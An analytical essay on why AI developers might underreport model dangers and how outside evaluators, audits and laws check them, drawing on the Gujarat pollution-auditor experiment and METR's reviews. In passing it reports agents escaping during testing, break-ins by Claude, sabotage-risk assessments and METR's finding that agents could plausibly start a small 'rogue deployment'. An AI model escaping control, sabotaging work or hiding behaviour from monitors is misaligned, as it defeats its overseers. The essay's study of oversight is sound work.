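Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's report that a model is harmless if the company usually gains from making its models sound dangerous. But the same company may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe, so its incentives depend on its audience.

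### How much there is to gain

Developers arguably have only weak incentives to mislead anyone about their models. A company gains by hiding a danger only if admitting it would have serious consequences, and developers still largely decide what those consequences are. Under SB 53, Alder can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. If it doesn't want to delay Tern, it could admit that Tern is over the threshold and weaken the safeguards that the threshold requires. Lying would then spare Alder only the embarrassment and trouble of changing the rule openly. If avoiding those is worth $1 million to Alder and discovery would cost it $100 million, a 1 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it from lying.

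According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models passed certain thresholds. Stein-Perlman similarly doubts that test results affect companies' decisions much.

This is a reason to trust companies' reports of danger, but not to expect companies to do much about the danger. It also doesn't fit every case. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over its cyber capabilities, so at least some findings do set developers back. They will set developers back further if governments attach duties to them that companies can't rewrite. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and impose "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*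 (2026). If a law made those limits depend on a developer's own test results, the developer would gain more from a low score.

### Where underreporting is most likely

A developer is most likely to underreport when its model is close to a threshold, crossing it would be expensive, and the company can't easily change the rule. Being short of money makes underreporting more likely, as it did among banks. But a company in this position will often skip a test or run it weakly rather than lie, because it can then tell the truth about what it found. SB 53 gives companies another reason to choose weak testing over lying, since it bans false statements but its low fines and vague standards do little to discourage weak testing.

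Withholding a bad result is attractive to a developer when outsiders have no reason to think it exists and few employees know about it. Lying outright makes sense mainly when the lie is unlikely to be discovered, or would be discovered too late to hurt the company. A large developer with many employees and a valuable reputation should seldom find lying worthwhile, though a small one that is about to run out of money might.

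Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of facts that only the developer can check. OpenAI would have had little chance of passing off a false score for Astra on the virology test, because SecureBio also ran the test and got a similar result. Understating how often agents had escaped during testing would have been much easier, because only OpenAI had the records.

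## What outside checks add, and what limits them

An outside evaluator can make underreporting harder by checking records that only the developer would otherwise see. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides how much access to give, and sometimes pays for the evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in India.

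### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

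Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for two years of new rules. Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

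At plants under the old rules, the audits were close to useless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Auditors put 73 percent of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19 percent for the engineers. Readings in that range make a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

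The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated fall from 23 percentage points to 19. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

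Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so unusually bad auditors were not the main problem with the old system. This is a reason to examine an AI evaluator's incentives even if everyone involved seems honest.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The rules probably reinforced one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still get more business if plants could choose among them. Misreporting also continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls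 harder that day.

A regulator could try something similar with Alder by assigning Tern an evaluator from an approved list, paying for the work with a levy on all developers, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeat tests would be the hard part. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but METR got a score of 0.51 on AI research tasks from the same model that Anthropic scored at 0.21. If evaluators lost money whenever a second team disagreed with them, they might use whatever method they expected that team to use, even if they knew a better one. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, whereas far fewer organisations can test a frontier model.

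### Money and relationships

AI developers mostly use something closer to Gujarat's old system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this, and that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out the conflict of interest, but the conflict remains, because an evaluator investing that much to work inside AI companies would not want to lose its first client.

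An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic could not punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee, but it could still decline to give METR access to the next model. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four developers, METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the study's design and smaller decisions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might have found those useful.

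Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

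He is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. But his conclusion is too strong if a "check" includes making it harder for a company to mislead people. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, including its view that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. These disagreements show that an evaluator with friends at a company can still contradict it in public, though they don't prove that METR is independent, since outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

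### How much METR could see

METR's arrangements with developers have varied a lot, even with the same developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on a written report, further questions and private evidence. A year later, Jurkovic and colleagues had only a written report.

| METR's work | What METR had | What the developer could do before publication |
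|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one employee interview | Review the text; Anthropic made no changes |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise private information |
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview | Edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
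| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal written report | Veto or redact; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Private version of the company's risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact private information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging the company's work or anyone else's, for example by corrupting safety research or hiding flaws in code. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. To check for misrepresentation, it then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR managed only one interview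 before it finished the review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into newer models, and METR couldn't verify them.

Anthropic had said that training put only negligible pressure on Claude's written reasoning, which the company monitors for bad behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had not found the error in the training records itself, but its question was very useful because it led people with access to those records to check them.

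Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic had searched its past tests and announced three break-ins by Claude. In August 2026, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

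In both cases, Anthropic found the fault while it was preparing material for an outsider. The SEC similarly says of financial controls that the prospect of an audit can lead managers to fix problems the auditor never sees. Counting only the faults that evaluators find would therefore understate what they contribute.

The published review also shows only part of METR's influence. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, while the final one lists 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had addressed many of them. These changes improved Anthropic's report but made it harder to judge how well the company had assessed itself before anyone checked. Readers know the earlier counts only because METR gave them in a footnote.

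When METR announced the review, it said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

Suppose 100 developers each write a safety report, and 30 of the reports are misleading. An outside reviewer catches 80 percent of the misleading reports and never criticises a sound one. The reviewer writes 24 critical reviews and 76 favourable ones, of which 6 are about misleading reports. A report with a favourable review therefore has about an 8 percent chance of being misleading.

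If every developer had a veto and used it to block any critical review, a favourable review would be just as reliable as before, because 6 of the 76 would still be wrong. But the 24 critical reviews would disappear, and the developers they covered would look the same as developers that nobody had reviewed.

Favourable reviews also become less reliable if a veto changes how developers or reviewers behave. If the 24 developers could each quietly hire a second reviewer, about 5 of them would get a favourable review, and 13 percent of favourable reviews would be wrong. If fear of a veto made reviewers so cautious that they caught only half of the misleading reports, 18 percent of favourable reviews would be wrong.

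Anthropic did not use its veto on the October 2026 review. But if a company did block a review, the public might never learn that it existed. A simple remedy would be to announce each review when it begins, so that a missing result would look suspicious.

The Frontier Risk Report had the opposite arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the final text, but each could have left, without METR telling anyone, until it agreed to the use of its private information. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. All four companies stayed in despite this unwelcome finding. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left, and the option to leave may have influenced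 METR even if nobody used it.

Redactions can also weaken a report by removing the reasons for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. With its November study of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving gaps unmarked. METR followed a weaker rule for the Frontier Risk Report, mentioning redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

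According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a six-member METR team has employee-like access to Anthropic, and the company can't veto the team's conclusions. But the November study shows that a company can remove a great deal without a veto.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even a well-supported public finding may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether such findings lead to change. The study collected 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and other evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, it picked out 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria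 for significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

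The 86 percent figure may overstate the share of serious findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have some reason to fix problems quietly, since describing a repair can draw attention to the flaw. But outsiders can't tell a company that does this from one that does nothing.

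In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once at about 10 percent of the plants that submitted audits. Plants reduced their pollution when auditors became more honest, presumably because their operators knew the regulator would read the reports. AI evaluators usually have no such authority behind them, so better evaluations could make the public better informed without making the models much safer.

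### Levels of access and assurance

"External evaluation" can mean anything from a few days of sending prompts to months inside a company. Two proposals from early 2026 would make the differences clearer. One, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.), distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time allowed for testing. It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. At the highest, they can examine the model's inner workings and know a great deal about how the company built it.

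When outside evaluators have limited access to a model, their errors mostly favour the developer. An evaluator with only the public version of Tern might score it at 41 percent, as Alder did at first, and appear to confirm that it was harmless. To reach 61 percent, the evaluator would need the version without refusals, the search tools and enough time to notice the fault in the grading program.

The other proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on how much confidence an audit justifies. It defines four AI assurance levels, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period up to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

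METR's 2025 review would fall well short of the top of this scale, since METR said a developer could have gamed it. But top-level assurance would be expensive and intrusive, and nobody yet knows how to provide all of it. The levels are useful mainly because they would stop a company from describing a light review as thorough.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

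- Evaluators should have full editorial control. Their organisations should have no other significant business with the developer, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Companies should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, evidence and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board.
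- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding would survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

Anthropic meets some of these conditions. It is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations in October. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it may do other business with Anthropic, and whether it meets the first condition depends on how much.

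The condition on publishing is weaker than it sounds because it lets companies redact material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and public safety. Anthropic could argue that its redactions to METR's November study fit this exception. The letter comes partly from people who run evaluation organisations and could gain work from it, but that is no reason to reject the conditions, which would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

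### What access can't solve

Developers can reasonably object to relying on outsiders because outsiders know less. Anthropic's staff have watched their models develop for months, while METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and depended mainly on information from the company. An evaluator may also misread an internal document that any employee would understand. But insiders sometimes misunderstand their own company. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong, which METR attributed to miscommunication inside the company. Outsiders may also ask more basic questions because they don't know what employees are expected to know.

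A second worry is that evaluators could leak secrets. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show evaluators this information and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls, and safeguards that other industries already use, could reduce the risks of deeper access. These measures make it safer to give evaluators access, but readers still have to trust evaluators whose evidence they can't see.

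Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other people can evaluate the evaluators. If an organisation spends two months inside a company and comes out with a single judgement about risk, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was too friendly. Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think readers should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She adds that rival developers would learn from the published details of one another's safety methods, which they now see mostly in outline.

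Anthropic's concern about helping rivals is partly compatible with this position, although the two seem to conflict. Describing how a company monitors its agents could help every developer prevent accidents, while explaining why its training has become more efficient would mostly help rivals build stronger models. The difficult cases are studies like METR's of research speed, in which the best evidence of danger is also the most valuable to competitors.

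Even with perfect access, evaluators would lack the settled standards that accountants have. Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Major developers have promised outsiders access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. The title's warning applies to the German banks, whose supervisors checked hundreds of models without seeing the interest rates that cast doubt on them. Six evaluators inside a large AI company could miss a lot in the same way. Before they arrive, they should decide what they would expect to find if the company's claims were false, then ask for the records that would show it.

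Few supporters of outside evaluation want it to replace developers' own tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a complement to internal assessment, and the AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluators as a complement to wider public transparency and access for independent researchers. Developers still need to run their own tests because a model can be dangerous inside the company long before outsiders arrive. But a developer may test less if it expects evaluators to catch what it misses, just as company managers may check their financial controls less carefully if they expect auditors to find the problems.

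### What the law requires

Most outside evaluation is still voluntary. Several companies, including Anthropic, pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some binding rules are coming. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

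How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors measure companies against and who hires them. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework can pass easily. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as American listed companies do, the auditors will have some of the same incentives that auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment. A state could reduce this problem cheaply by having a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' work.

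The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable models, and companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two main exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

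The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work, but the developer decides whether the models are similar. As with a DPIA, a firm that reaches a reassuring conclusion can avoid having it checked. If Alder underestimated Tern's capabilities, it might wrongly claim that Tern's successor was just as safe. The exception for failed searches is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a company could exploit it by offering terms so poor that no qualified evaluator would accept them.

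In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined American legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory and put evaluators inside the leading companies. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would answer part of Gyges's criticism, since developers could no longer send evaluators away.

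David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The concern is plausible because evaluation has fixed costs. A team of evaluators that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a developer's revenue if it earned $20 billion, but 10 percent if it earned $200 million. Exempting small developers would reduce much of this burden, and California and New York already limit their strictest requirements to companies with revenue above $500 million.

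Sacks's criticism is about who would benefit from the rules, which could help Anthropic and still make AI safer. But under a law like this, a finding could keep a company from using its best model for three months, so the company would care much more about who the evaluators were and what they wrote. Congress would then have a stronger reason to copy Gujarat and let someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.
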